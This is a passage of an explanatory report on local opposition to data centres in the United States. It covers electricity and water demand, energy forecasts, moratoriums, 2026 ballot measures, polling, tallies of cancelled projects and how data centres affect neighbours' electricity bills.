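# Local opposition to data centres: electricity prices, water, land use and how countries permit construction

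## What is a data centre, and what does it need from the place where it is built?

A data centre is a building, or a group of buildings, that houses large numbers of computers and the equipment that powers, connects and cools them. Banks, hospitals, video services and government agencies rely on data centres. In an AI data centre, many of the computers contain accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. Companies use these computers to train AI models and then run the finished models for users, a step called inference. Residents of many places, above all in the United States, now oppose new data centres, and most of their complaints concern what a site takes from its surroundings or releases into them.

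The computers, or servers, sit in racks about the size of a large refrigerator. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, attributes about 60% of the electricity used in a modern data centre to servers and up to 10% to storage and networking equipment together. Cooling takes about 7% in an efficient large facility and over 30% in a less efficient small one.

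Data centres also differ in who owns and uses them. A company runs an enterprise data centre, sometimes no bigger than a room, for its own records and software. The owner of a colocation data centre leases space, power and cooling to other companies, which bring their own computers. Hyperscale operators, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, own and run very large data centres for their own services. Definitions vary, but industry analysts generally call a facility hyperscale if it has at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of space and a power rating above 100 megawatts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress.

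Colocation sites can be just as big. In *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study of data centres and public water systems, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute about 48% of US data-centre electricity use in 2024 to colocation and 36–40% to hyperscale. A single tenant may lease a whole colocation site, so the firm that applies for permission to build is not always the firm whose computers will fill it.

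### Why the industry counts in megawatts

A watt measures the rate at which something uses electricity. A kilowatt (kW) is 1,000 watts, a megawatt (MW) is 1,000 kW, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Developers describe projects in megawatts because power limits how many chips a site can run, and floor area is a poor guide to that number. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and by 2027 one rack of servers could have the peak demand of 65 households. A project's capacity in megawatts also gives a rough idea of its cost. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40,000 to $50,000 per kW, including computers, so a 1 GW campus would cost $40 billion to $50 billion.

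The Congressional Research Service estimates that roughly 100 MW meets the electricity needs of 80,000 US households, and that 1 GW would meet those of 800,000. At about two and a half people per household, a 100 MW site needs as much electricity as all the homes in a city of 200,000 people, and a 1 GW site as much as the homes in a city of two million. The city's total demand would be higher because it also has shops, offices and factories. The IEA says the largest data centre under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households.

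These comparisons assume that a site draws its full rated power day and night, which few do. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 update of a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) study, estimates that data centres use only about 50% of their grid connection capacity, because operators keep a margin for failures and maintenance. On that estimate, a site with a 100 MW connection draws 50 MW on average, as much as 40,000 homes. Announced figures call for even more caution, because new data centres fill up over several years and their actual peak usually stays well below the stated maximum, according to *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body that utilities largely fund.

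### How much US electricity data centres use

Analysts measure annual electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh), each equal to a billion kilowatt-hours. A constant load of 100 MW would use about 0.9 TWh a year. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Their main projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8%, with the share ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%.

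These numbers come from multiplying the number of servers and accelerators that manufacturers have shipped or expect to ship by the average power each one draws. The result is then multiplied by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. The national average PUE was 1.45 in 2024, so for every 100 units of electricity used for computing, another 45 went to cooling and other overheads. Facilities that serve AI equipment have a much lower PUE, about 1.15.

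The result depends heavily on how hard AI servers work, and there is little data on that. The main case assumes that in 2030 servers doing inference will run at 20% of their full computing load on average, and that idle AI servers draw 20% of their rated power. Raising both figures to 30% lifts the 2030 total to 782 TWh. Shortening the assumed life of AI chips from five years to four lowers it to 590 TWh. The published range runs from the total with all the low assumptions to the total with all the high ones. Either combination is unlikely, and the researchers treat both as stress tests. For lack of better data, the main case also counts every custom AI chip shipped worldwide as being in the United States, which raises the estimate because some of these chips, including some of Google's, run abroad.

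EPRI instead starts from a count of construction projects and varies the share that developers finish by 2030. Its low case includes most of the projects under construction and a quarter of those in advanced planning. Its high case includes all the projects in both groups, plus 30% of those in early planning.

| Forecast for 2030 | Starting point | US data-centre use | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
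| Smith and colleagues | Chip and server shipments, data to late 2025 | 649 TWh (521–843) | 11.8% (9.5–15.3%) |
| EPRI | Projects under construction or planned | about 380–790 TWh | 9%, 13% or 17% |
| IEA | Server shipments, data to early 2025 | about 430 TWh | about 8%, on the national total that Smith and colleagues use |

The percentages are hard to compare because the forecasters divide by different totals. Smith and colleagues use a forecast of about 5,500 TWh for national electricity use in 2030, whereas EPRI's high case implies a total closer to 4,650 TWh. On EPRI's total, the LBNL projection of 649 TWh would be about 14% of national use.

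The gap between the LBNL and IEA projections is wider, even though their methods are similar, and Smith and colleagues attribute it to different assumptions about chip shipments. In its 2026 update the IEA kept its global projection at around 950 TWh in 2030, citing shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections. The LBNL projection for the United States alone would be two-thirds of that. Smith and colleagues do not model changes in grid power availability or regulation, so their 11.8% is best read as what the chip forecasts imply if buildings and power supplies keep up. Forecasts also change quickly. BloombergNEF, a research firm, expects US data centres to need 194 GW by 2035, about 20% of the country's power and 83% more than it forecast the previous December, according to TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026).

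Even present electricity use is an estimate, because no agency meters data centres as a group. For 2025, the growth rate in the LBNL study implies about 234 TWh. The International Data Center Authority, a think tank, estimated 256 TWh (E&E News, *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*), and the Energy Institute estimated nearly 313 TWh (McCarthy 2026). Total US consumption that year was about 4,200 TWh, judging by the federal figures in Facilities Dive, so data centres used roughly 5.5% to 7.5% of it. The Energy Information Administration, the federal energy statistics agency, began a pilot survey of 196 companies in March 2026, but answers are voluntary (EIA 2026). An earlier pilot approached 50 facilities and got nine replies.

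Data centres cluster, so local figures for their electricity use matter more to a host community than national averages. They already use more than 25% of Virginia's electricity, and EPRI projects a share of 41–59% by 2030. A Harvard-led study, described in Aldern's *Data centers’ electricity use is soaring* (2026), found that hyperscale sites alone account for 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states. Data centres also make up a larger share of the growth in electricity use than of the total. The IEA estimates in *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand* that they contributed around half of the increase in US electricity consumption in 2025.

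### Land, a grid connection and backup power

A data centre needs land, a connection to the grid, cooling and backup power. The land has to hold the computer halls, a substation, cooling plant and generators, and the largest projects are campuses of several buildings. Developers increasingly look for places with plenty of power, available land and fast permitting, according to EPRI, and tax breaks still influence where they go.

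Power usually takes the longest of these to obtain. Connecting a data centre to the grid, known as interconnection, involves study, approval and construction. The grid operator first works out whether the network can carry the new load safely and which upgrades it would need. The IEA found that a data centre can open within two to three years, but the wait for a connection can reach five to ten years in many jurisdictions. Queues have grown as a result. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026. The state's record peak demand is 85 GW, but developers will build only part of the capacity requested.

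Some developers plan to build gas-fired power plants on site instead. The IEA calculates that they would have to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand to supply a data centre reliably this way.

When the normal power supply fails, batteries in an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) take over at once and carry the load while backup generators, typically diesel, start up. Operators seldom need either, but they must still have the generators on site, which produce exhaust and noise whenever they run. Batteries now also help smooth out the demand from AI servers, whose load can swing by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

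### Cooling and water

Nearly all the electricity that enters a server leaves it as heat, and the site has to move that heat outdoors. The cooling method largely determines how much water the site uses.

Evaporative cooling uses water directly. Cooling towers spray water over surfaces, and some of it evaporates, carrying heat away. Operators must keep replacing the water that evaporates and flush out water in which minerals have built up, a waste stream called blowdown. The method is attractive in hot places mainly because it needs relatively little electricity.

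Closed-loop cooling circulates the same water or other coolant through sealed pipes, sometimes right up to the chips. Closed loops can cut water use by up to 70% compared with open evaporative systems, according to UGA Extension, the University of Georgia's public advice service, though they cost more and are more complex. The loop still has to release its heat, and if it does so through a cooling tower, the site still evaporates water. The term "closed-loop cooling" can therefore mislead a town that doesn't know how the site will release its heat.

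Dry cooling releases the heat to outside air with fans and, in warm weather, compressors. It uses little or no water but more electricity than evaporative cooling, especially on hot days, when the grid is often under strain. Han and colleagues cite one technology company as saying that, at its planned campuses in Louisiana, evaporative cooling lowers electricity demand at the summer peak by 25–35% compared with dry cooling. In cool climates or seasons, operators can also cool with cold outside air or water, using little extra equipment.

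People arguing over water often confuse withdrawal, which is all the water a user takes from a source, with consumption, which is the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return. A household returns most of the water it withdraws through the sewer, whereas a data centre that uses evaporative cooling sends most of it into the air. Han and colleagues estimate that US data centres evaporate about 75% of the water they withdraw, compared with roughly 12% for other users of public water systems. A water utility must be able to deliver all the water a data centre withdraws, but the local basin loses only the part that is consumed.

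Relative to what households use, a data centre generally needs less water than electricity. A 100 MW site directly consumes about as much water as 2,600 households, according to an IEA estimate quoted by the Congressional Research Service, while its electricity would supply 80,000. The water figure is an average across cooling methods and excludes the water that power plants use to generate the site's electricity. Annual figures also don't show how much more water evaporative cooling systems need on the hottest days.

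### What goes into an electricity bill

A household's electricity bill mainly covers generation (producing the power), transmission (moving it long distances on high-voltage lines) and distribution (delivering it over local wires). The wholesale price is what utilities pay generators, and the retail price is what customers pay. A jump in wholesale prices reaches households only in part, and often late, because retail prices also cover the wires.

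In the United States, state regulators set or approve most retail electricity prices. They decide how much investor-owned utilities, which are private electricity companies, may charge and how much profit they may earn. City-owned utilities and customer-owned cooperatives mostly set their own prices. In some states, the regulated utility owns the power plants as well as the wires. Other states have restructured markets, where power producers compete and the regulator has less control over the generation part of the bill.

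Some costs of supplying electricity, such as fuel, rise with every kilowatt-hour, but a power line costs about the same however much electricity it carries. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) explains that retail prices must also recover these fixed costs, so they partly follow the average cost of the whole system. A new data centre can therefore raise or lower its neighbours' bills, depending on what the utility has to build for it and who pays.

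### The approvals a project may need

Each of these demands can require its own approval, and a project can stall if it lacks just one. A land-use authority decides whether a data centre can be built on the site, and may limit its height and noise or set a minimum distance from homes. The utility or grid operator must agree to connect it. Diesel generators and on-site gas plants may need air permits. A developer may also need a water supply commitment from the local utility or a right to draw from a river or aquifer, and often a separate permit to discharge blowdown.

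## How widespread is local opposition, and how much construction has it stopped?

Until 2025, most opposition to data centres in the United States consisted of separate disputes over individual sites. Heatmap, a climate news company that also sells research on energy and data-centre projects, counted two data centres cancelled after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, 21 of them in the second half of the year (Gizmodo, *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back*, 2026). Part of the increase reflects the growing number of proposals (Bisnow, *'Playing Catch-Up'*, 2026). Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, traces the movement's roots to Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution and lack of public oversight at a site run by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

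In January 2026, S&P Global's *Data center opposition gains momentum as power demand spikes* (2026) described disputes from the suburbs of northern Virginia to the Columbia River in the north-west. State legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of the year, and 14 states considered a statewide moratorium, according to *Q1 2026* (2026) by Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it in April. By September, New York had a year-long moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and the governor of Texas had ordered a pause on grid connections.

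Data Center Watch listed 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, Fortune (2026) reported. By the second quarter it listed 843, with groups in every US state except Hawaii, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Similar campaigns have appeared in Europe, Australia and South Africa, but nearly all the systematic counts cover only the United States.

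### Local moratoriums

A moratorium is a temporary legal halt on accepting or approving applications to build. Local governments typically adopt one to gain time to write permanent rules. By early November 2026, the Digital Infrastructure Governance & Society (DIGS) lab, a research group linked to the University of Virginia, had found more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states (Hunter, 2026, *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy*). The United States has roughly 39,000 counties, municipalities and townships, so about 1% of them have a moratorium.

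Most of these moratoriums are recent. The lab reviewed 73 that local governments passed in June, 66 in July and 57 in August, more than in the first five months of the year combined. For September it reviewed only 28, which suggests that the peak has passed, although the lab is still compiling later records. One year is the most common length among the 126 moratoriums in the lab's database, and local governments have extended at least 25 of them. Several cities and counties in California began with 45-day emergency ordinances, then extended them by months or years. Many of the current moratoriums will expire between December 2026 and the summer of 2027.

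Some places have imposed pauses before any developer applied. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) gives several other examples. Harpersville, Alabama, paused applications for six months because developers had approached neighbouring towns, and Independence County, Arkansas, adopted a moratorium through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Officials in such places generally describe the pause as a precaution.

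*Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) argues that moratoriums of this kind show how far concern has spread but stop little construction. The paper, written for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts, examined four Indiana counties with moratoriums and found no data centres and no projects beyond an early stage. Maine, whose governor vetoed the statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. However, the analysis dates from June, before local governments adopted most of the moratoriums in the DIGS count and before the pause in Texas, where developers plan far more capacity than in Maine.

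### The ballot measures of November 2026

In the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided dozens of local measures on data centres, and nearly all of them went against development. The broadcaster CNBC counted 41 measures that would restrict construction, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ballotpedia, an online election encyclopedia, counted 47.

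The two totals cover different periods. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) gives Ballotpedia's total of 47 for the year up to 13 November, whereas CNBC counted a single day. Hunter also gives 47 but dates all the votes to 3 November. Even identical totals can cover different sets of measures, as *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026) also gave a total of 41 in October, but in eight states.

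Analysts also classify the questions differently. Hunter divides the 47 into 34 measures to restrict data centres, of which voters approved 33, and 13 that favoured development, all of which voters rejected. McCauley classifies them by outcome and reports 46 results that limit data centres and one that favours them. CNBC may have counted some of the favourable questions as restrictions, since voting "no" to permitting a project has much the same effect as voting "yes" to blocking it. The industry's only win on 3 November was in Harwood, North Dakota.

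The measures that passed range from temporary moratoriums to permanent bans, and include new zoning limits and requirements for voter approval. Janesville, Wisconsin, will hold a vote on any project worth more than $450 million at a former car plant. Perry, Ohio, will require financial guarantees from developers in return for tax incentives. Two communities in Kansas banned large data centres and some battery storage.

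The 13 measures that favoured development won an average of 20.2% of the vote. That average is a poor guide to national opinion, because these questions reach the ballot mostly where a dispute already exists. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mahoney, so their supporters had already organised.

Ballotpedia listed four more measures for December. Two referendums in Clarksville, Arkansas, concerned up to $55 billion in bonds to finance data-centre development, but did not directly decide whether the developer could build. Hollis, Maine, scheduled a vote on a 180-day moratorium covering data centres as small as 2,500 square feet. Mandan, North Dakota, scheduled a vote on banning projects of 25 MW or more.

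### What the polls asked

National polls avoid the ballot measures' bias towards places with a dispute, but they ask most people about a hypothetical data centre. In March 2026 the polling company Gallup asked 1,000 adults whether they would favour or oppose the construction of a data centre "in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Gallup, 2026) reports that 71% were opposed (48% strongly) and 27% were in favour (7% strongly). In the same survey, 53% opposed a nuclear power plant in their area. Opposition to a local nuclear plant has never exceeded 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

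Other polls found somewhat lower opposition, largely because they gave people more ways to answer. The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* asked more than 3,200 adults a question with almost the same wording and found 65% opposed and less than 20% in favour. At least 15% took neither side, compared with 3% in Gallup's poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports 61% opposed, 14% in favour and 25% neither in favour nor opposed.

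Annenberg had asked the same question in the spring, when 49% were opposed and 21% in favour. Gallup found 71% opposed at around the same time. With the undecided left out, the two results are close, at 70% opposed in Annenberg's survey and 72% in Gallup's. Roughly a quarter to a third of the public therefore seems to have no firm view and will lean towards opposition if pressed.

Polls that asked the same question more than once show opposition rising during 2026. In Annenberg's polling, opposition rose by 12 points. Quinnipiac University found that 65% of voters opposed a data centre in their community in March and 72% did in September (Thornton 2026, *Data Center Restrictions Make the Ballot in Dozens of US Cities*).

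### Why people object

Gallup followed its March poll with an April survey of 2,054 members of its panel. Half of opponents said their main concern was the use of resources such as water and electricity, according to The Verge Today (2026). Quality of life came next, followed by the cost of living, including utility bills, then pollution, including noise. Negative views of AI itself ranked lower among the leading reasons.

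Concerns rank in a similar order in records of disputes. The DIGS lab found that most of the stated reasons for moratoriums that local governments adopted in response to residents' concerns involved utility rates, water use or higher costs. Heatmap reviewed press coverage of contested projects in 2025 and found water cited in more than 40% of cases, ahead of energy use and electricity prices. These rankings show what worries people, and later sections examine how far the evidence on bills and water supports those worries.

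Secrecy hardly appears in the polls, but it dominates many local fights. *Community Opposition to AI Data Centers* (Gutierrez, 2026), written for the climate consultancy Carbon Direct (now Relae), studied 46 projects that opposition had stopped or stalled between January 2024 and May 2026. For seven of them, Gutierrez collected nearly 500 documents, including council minutes, campaign material and news reports, and used a language model to help sort the arguments. Complaints about nondisclosure agreements, hidden owners and private negotiations recurred more consistently than any others.

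Polls probably miss resentment over secret negotiations because people with no project nearby haven't experienced them. Developers have commercial reasons for confidentiality, since naming a famous buyer can raise the price of land and show competitors where the company plans to expand. But residents may not hear of a project until officials have discussed it for months.

In Franklin Township, Indiana, Google hid behind a company called Deep Meadow Ventures for nearly six months, until a resident's public-records request led a local journalist to identify it. Crowds chanted "Go away, Google!" outside the council meeting, and Google withdrew minutes before the decisive vote. In Peculiar, Missouri, the board voted six to none in April 2024 to rezone land for a data centre. Six months later, after anger over a nondisclosure agreement, the same board voted unanimously to remove data centres from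 its zoning code. Residents' suspicions can also be wrong. In Monroe County, Georgia, residents attacked an agreement that concerned a different project and that the county had refused to sign.

Gutierrez chose these seven cases to show a range of disputes and does not claim they are typical. All seven projects failed or stalled, so the study cannot show whether secrecy is less common in projects that succeed.

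Distrust of AI seems to matter less than the practical complaints, although all of these polls, except perhaps Quinnipiac's, mentioned AI in the question or asked about it elsewhere. In Annenberg's results, opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points while expectations of how AI would affect the country barely changed. Worsening views of AI therefore probably do not explain the rise, though dislike of AI may account for some of the earlier opposition.

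### Who the opponents are

Opposition is bipartisan. In Gallup's March poll, 75% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 63% of Republicans were against a local data centre. The gap between the parties was wider for strong opposition, at 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. Both Republican-run and Democratic-run states have adopted restrictions.

Income and education made little difference to opposition. It was 71% among people in households earning less than $50,000, 74% in the middle group and 67% among those earning $100,000 or more. It was 72% among college graduates and 70% among people with no education beyond high school. Women were more likely than men to be opposed (76% to 68%). Gallup interviewed only about 1,000 people, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

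Communities that stop projects are also close to the national average, though slightly richer. Around the 46 sites that Gutierrez studied, median household income was about $82,000, compared with $77,000 nationally. The Environmental Protection Agency flags communities that rank in the top fifth nationally for their share of low-income residents or people of colour. Only two of the 46 met that threshold for income, and four for race.

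Gutierrez suggests that poorer communities lack the organisations needed to win. But the study has no comparison group of projects that went ahead, so the data would look the same if developers proposed fewer projects near poorer communities. Mahoney writes that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour, which would support Gutierrez's explanation. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, a poor area did win, with help from regional and national groups. The county board refused to rezone land for a campus with a 3,500 MW gas plant after the Southern Environmental Law Center released a Harvard study estimating $625 million in health costs.

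The stopped projects are concentrated where the industry is, with 11 of the 46 in Virginia, seven in Indiana and five in Texas. Petitions are a poor guide to where opponents live. A Change.org petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, over a third of all those that Data Center Watch counted on the site that quarter, but many of the signatories probably live far away.

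### How many projects opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch, Heatmap and Relae publish the most widely cited tallies, and each has its own rule for deciding what counts.

Data Center Watch's totals include both projects that opponents blocked and projects they only delayed. Its first report covered $64 billion of projects up to March 2025, which Introl's *The $64 Billion Backlash* breaks down into $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. For all of 2025, Data Center Watch counted 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

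Heatmap counts only cancellations that followed sustained local opposition. Its researchers continuously survey public officials, regulatory filings and local media. According to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), the dollar total is an undercount, because developers disclose planned investment for only about 60% of projects. But a cancellation that follows opposition may also have other causes, such as a lost tenant or an expensive grid connection.

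Relae has the strictest rule on causes. It counts a project only if it is at least 100 MW or explicitly intended for AI, and only if opposition directly led to a refusal, a political reversal or a stall. It excludes projects that failed for other reasons, such as grid connection problems. Relae counted 16 stopped projects between July and September 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*).

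| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 2025 | 48 | $156bn |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | January–March 2026 | 75 | about $130bn |
| Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | April–June 2026 | 45 | $68bn |
| Heatmap | Cancelled after sustained opposition | January–September 2026 | not stated | at least $260bn |
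| Heatmap | Cancelled after sustained opposition | July–September 2026 | not stated | about $130bn |
| Relae | Stopped directly by opposition | July–September 2026 | 16 | $64bn |

Heatmap's total for the same three months is twice Relae's. The stricter rule explains some of the gap, and how projects are valued probably explains more. Relae lists Amazon's planned campus in Warrenton, Virginia, at $39 million, the price of the land alone, because Amazon did not disclose the cost of the campus. Other entries include the cost of buildings, and some may include the computers, which cost far more.

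Counts of projects differ just as much. *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (Smolaks, 2026) draws on research by the Uptime Institute, an industry advisory body. It reports four cancellations by late February 2026 and another four projects unlikely to go ahead. Data Center Watch counted 75 disrupted projects from January to March. Its inclusion of delayed projects can explain much of the difference, which is too large to be explained by the extra month.

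The trackers do not always confirm each other independently. Gutierrez used Data Center Watch as a source, cites Heatmap, and gives the same totals as Heatmap for 2024 and 2025. All three trackers also sell data or advice about local opposition, and SemiAnalysis likewise sells the forecasts that Knuhtsen and colleagues use to play down that opposition.

Withdrawals are the hardest cases to attribute to local opposition. In 20 of the 46 projects that Gutierrez studied, the developer pulled out before a formal vote, and another 14 had only stalled. Local authorities had formally refused seven and banned three through zoning. More recent cases are clearer because local governments have become readier to refuse projects themselves. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that of the 16 projects Relae counted in the third quarter of 2026, local governments refused seven,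 zoning bans stopped four and developers withdrew five. There is little doubt about who stopped the first 11.

### How much of total construction that represents

Most projects still face no organised opposition. In January 2026, campaigners were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centres, or 13%, according to Bisnow. Heatmap found at the time that about 40% of projects facing sustained opposition were cancelled. These figures imply that opposition would stop around 5% of planned projects.

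The share has since grown. By October, Heatmap estimated that projects worth roughly $1 trillion faced sustained opposition, and that developers had cancelled about half of the projects that met a backlash during the year. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 US projects, worth about $3 trillion, that developers plan to start building between 2026 and 2030. On these figures, opponents are contesting about a third of planned investment, and the $260 billion cancelled in 2026 equals about 9%. The two companies keep separate lists, so these shares are approximate.

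Heatmap compares its $260 billion figure for cancelled projects with the more than $800 billion that the largest US technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. That ratio, almost a third, overstates the loss because the cost of a cancelled project would have been spread over several years, while the $800 billion covers one year and includes spending on sites already under construction.

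The 45 projects disrupted in the second quarter made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period. The share among all new projects may be lower, because a group that studies opposition is likely to notice contested projects first.

Power is a better measure of lost computing capacity than money, but fewer projects disclose it. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have needed at least 4.7 GW. For 2026, Heatmap's $260 billion corresponds to 5 to 6.5 GW at the IEA's cost of $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt. The true figure could be several times higher, since many announced values probably exclude the computers. The data firm Sightline Climate expected about 12 GW of new US capacity to open in 2026, so the cancelled proposals are large enough to matter if developers would really have built them.

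### Why announced capacity overstates real plans

Many of the projects that local opposition stopped would not have been built anyway. A developer can announce a huge campus at little cost, before it has a customer, financing or a grid connection, and some ask several utilities for power when they plan to build only one campus. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 GW of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of this as phantom demand. They estimate that pending requests from large users total more than 1,000 GW across the country.

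Announcements can also make delays look worse than they are. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a February 2026 report by Sightline, which found that up to 11 GW of capacity due that year showed no sign of construction and that as many as half of the world's projects due that year could face delays. Some news outlets later turned this into a claim that half of US data centres had been cancelled. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who check filings against satellite images, reply that the two largest hyperscale operators alone have more under construction than the 5 GW Sightline found under construction in the United States. Over the previous six months, they had changed their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1% for sites that hyperscale operators build themselves, and by less than 5% for colocation.

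They argue that opposition mostly stops projects that were still in early planning. By their rule of thumb, a project is likely to go ahead once it has at least two of the following: land, a source of power and approved permits. Most cancelled projects had fewer than two of these, so no equipment maker lost an order.

This is good evidence that opposition has barely affected the capacity opening in 2026, but much weaker evidence about later years. SemiAnalysis itself estimates that a data centre can take more than four years from land purchase to completion, so a site refused in 2026 might not have opened until around 2030. Every large project also starts as an early-stage proposal, and a refusal at that stage can stop a serious plan as easily as a speculative one.

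Opposition sometimes delays well-funded projects. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. The developers proposed two gas-fired power systems, each just below the pollution level that triggers stricter review. State regulators questioned the pollution estimates, received about 7,155 comments and ordered a public hearing. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, but these still need a gas pipeline that does not yet have its approvals. SemiAnalysis now expects the first power in 2029, although Oracle has told investors that it will start handing over capacity in the first half of 2027. Organised opponents slowed every step, but the missing pipeline and the permit problems might have delayed the project anyway, so this case is hard to classify in a tally that records only one cause per project.

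### Where blocked projects go

The developer of a blocked project may still build the capacity elsewhere. Large operators commonly hold land in several places, and Knuhtsen and colleagues report that these operators increasingly withdraw before a vote to avoid a public defeat that other counties could cite. They may then move to a friendlier county, submit a smaller design or choose unincorporated land that needs fewer approvals. Google's last-minute withdrawal in Indiana, for example, allowed it to reapply after three months, whereas a refusal would have meant waiting a year.

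Nobody has published a reliable count of how many projects move to another site. Gutierrez found that developers had withdrawn and revised only three of the 46 projects, but this would miss a company that dropped one site and quietly expanded another. Tallies of cancelled projects don't subtract replacements, so they overstate the national loss even when every entry is correct. But they also omit sites that developers never proposed because they expected opposition, which biases the tallies in the other direction.

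Opposition can also fail, as in Saline, Michigan, where construction of a $16 billion data centre began weeks after residents voted against it. Moving a project takes time and money, and how much depends on how many other places have land, power and a willing local government. Local moratoriums in 45 states reduce the number of such places, and the pause in Texas reduces it further, since Texas has been one of the main destinations for projects that could not get power or approval elsewhere.

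## How can a data centre change what its neighbours pay for electricity?

A new data centre can raise or lower other customers' electricity bills. It affects them through four routes: the wholesale price of electricity, payments that keep power plants available, spending on new lines, and the sharing of existing fixed costs. The first three usually push bills up, and the last pushes them down. Residents who oppose data centres often expect to pay for the extra electricity, while developers argue that a large customer brings down the average cost for everyone.

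### The routes from demand to bills

Grid operators meet demand by running the cheapest available power plants first and adding more expensive ones as demand rises. In a wholesale market, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price for all of them. A data centre runs day and night, so it brings costlier plants into use in many hours, and its neighbours then pay more for electricity they were already using. The price can rise steeply when supply is tight. In 2025 the average gas-fired unit in the United States cost about $47 per megawatt-hour (MWh) to run, and the average oil-fired unit about $356, according to *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026).

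This effect is weaker where a regulated utility owns its power plants. Its customers pay for the extra fuel, but they don't pay a higher market price for power from its existing plants. The effect also weakens over time if companies can build new plants, because more supply brings the wholesale price back down.

Some regions also pay power plants to be available in a future year, whether or not they run. When the grid operator expects more demand, it has to buy more of this capacity, and the price can rise for all of it. Electricity suppliers pass the cost on to their customers.

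New lines and substations add costs that last for decades. A regulated utility adds these investments to its rate base, the value of the assets on which it may earn a return from customers. The investment needed depends heavily on the site. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) placed the same 5 GW of data centres at six points on a model of the Texas grid. With the cheapest mix of new plants and lines, the annual cost of the investment ranged from $137 million at Austin to $252 million at Childress, a small town in the north of the state.

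A data centre can lower its neighbours' bills by sharing the fixed costs of the electricity system. If the existing lines and plants have enough spare capacity to supply it, its payments help cover their cost, so other customers pay less towards that cost for each kilowatt-hour they use.

### When the average price falls

A new data centre lowers the average price of electricity if supplying it costs less per kilowatt-hour than the present average. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year at a total cost of $1.4 billion, or 14 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre drawing 230 MW around the clock would add about 2 TWh a year. The average price would fall if supplying that electricity added less than $0.28 billion to the utility's annual costs (2 TWh at 14 cents per kilowatt-hour), and rise if it added more.

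| Case | Total cost | Sales | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $1.4bn | 10 TWh | 14 cents |
| Data centre adds $0.1bn of cost | $1.5bn | 12 TWh | 12.5 cents |
| Data centre adds $0.4bn of cost | $1.8bn | 12 TWh | 15 cents |
| Utility commits $0.3bn a year, but the customer never arrives | $1.7bn | 10 TWh | 17 cents |

Neighbours' electricity bills rise most when a planned data centre is never built. The utility still has to pay for the lines and power plants it committed to, and only its existing customers are left to cover the cost.

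In a restructured market, the extra cost also includes any increase in the price of the original 10 TWh. If the data centre raises the wholesale price by 1 cent per kWh, that electricity costs the utility $0.1 billion more, not counting the power it buys for the data centre.

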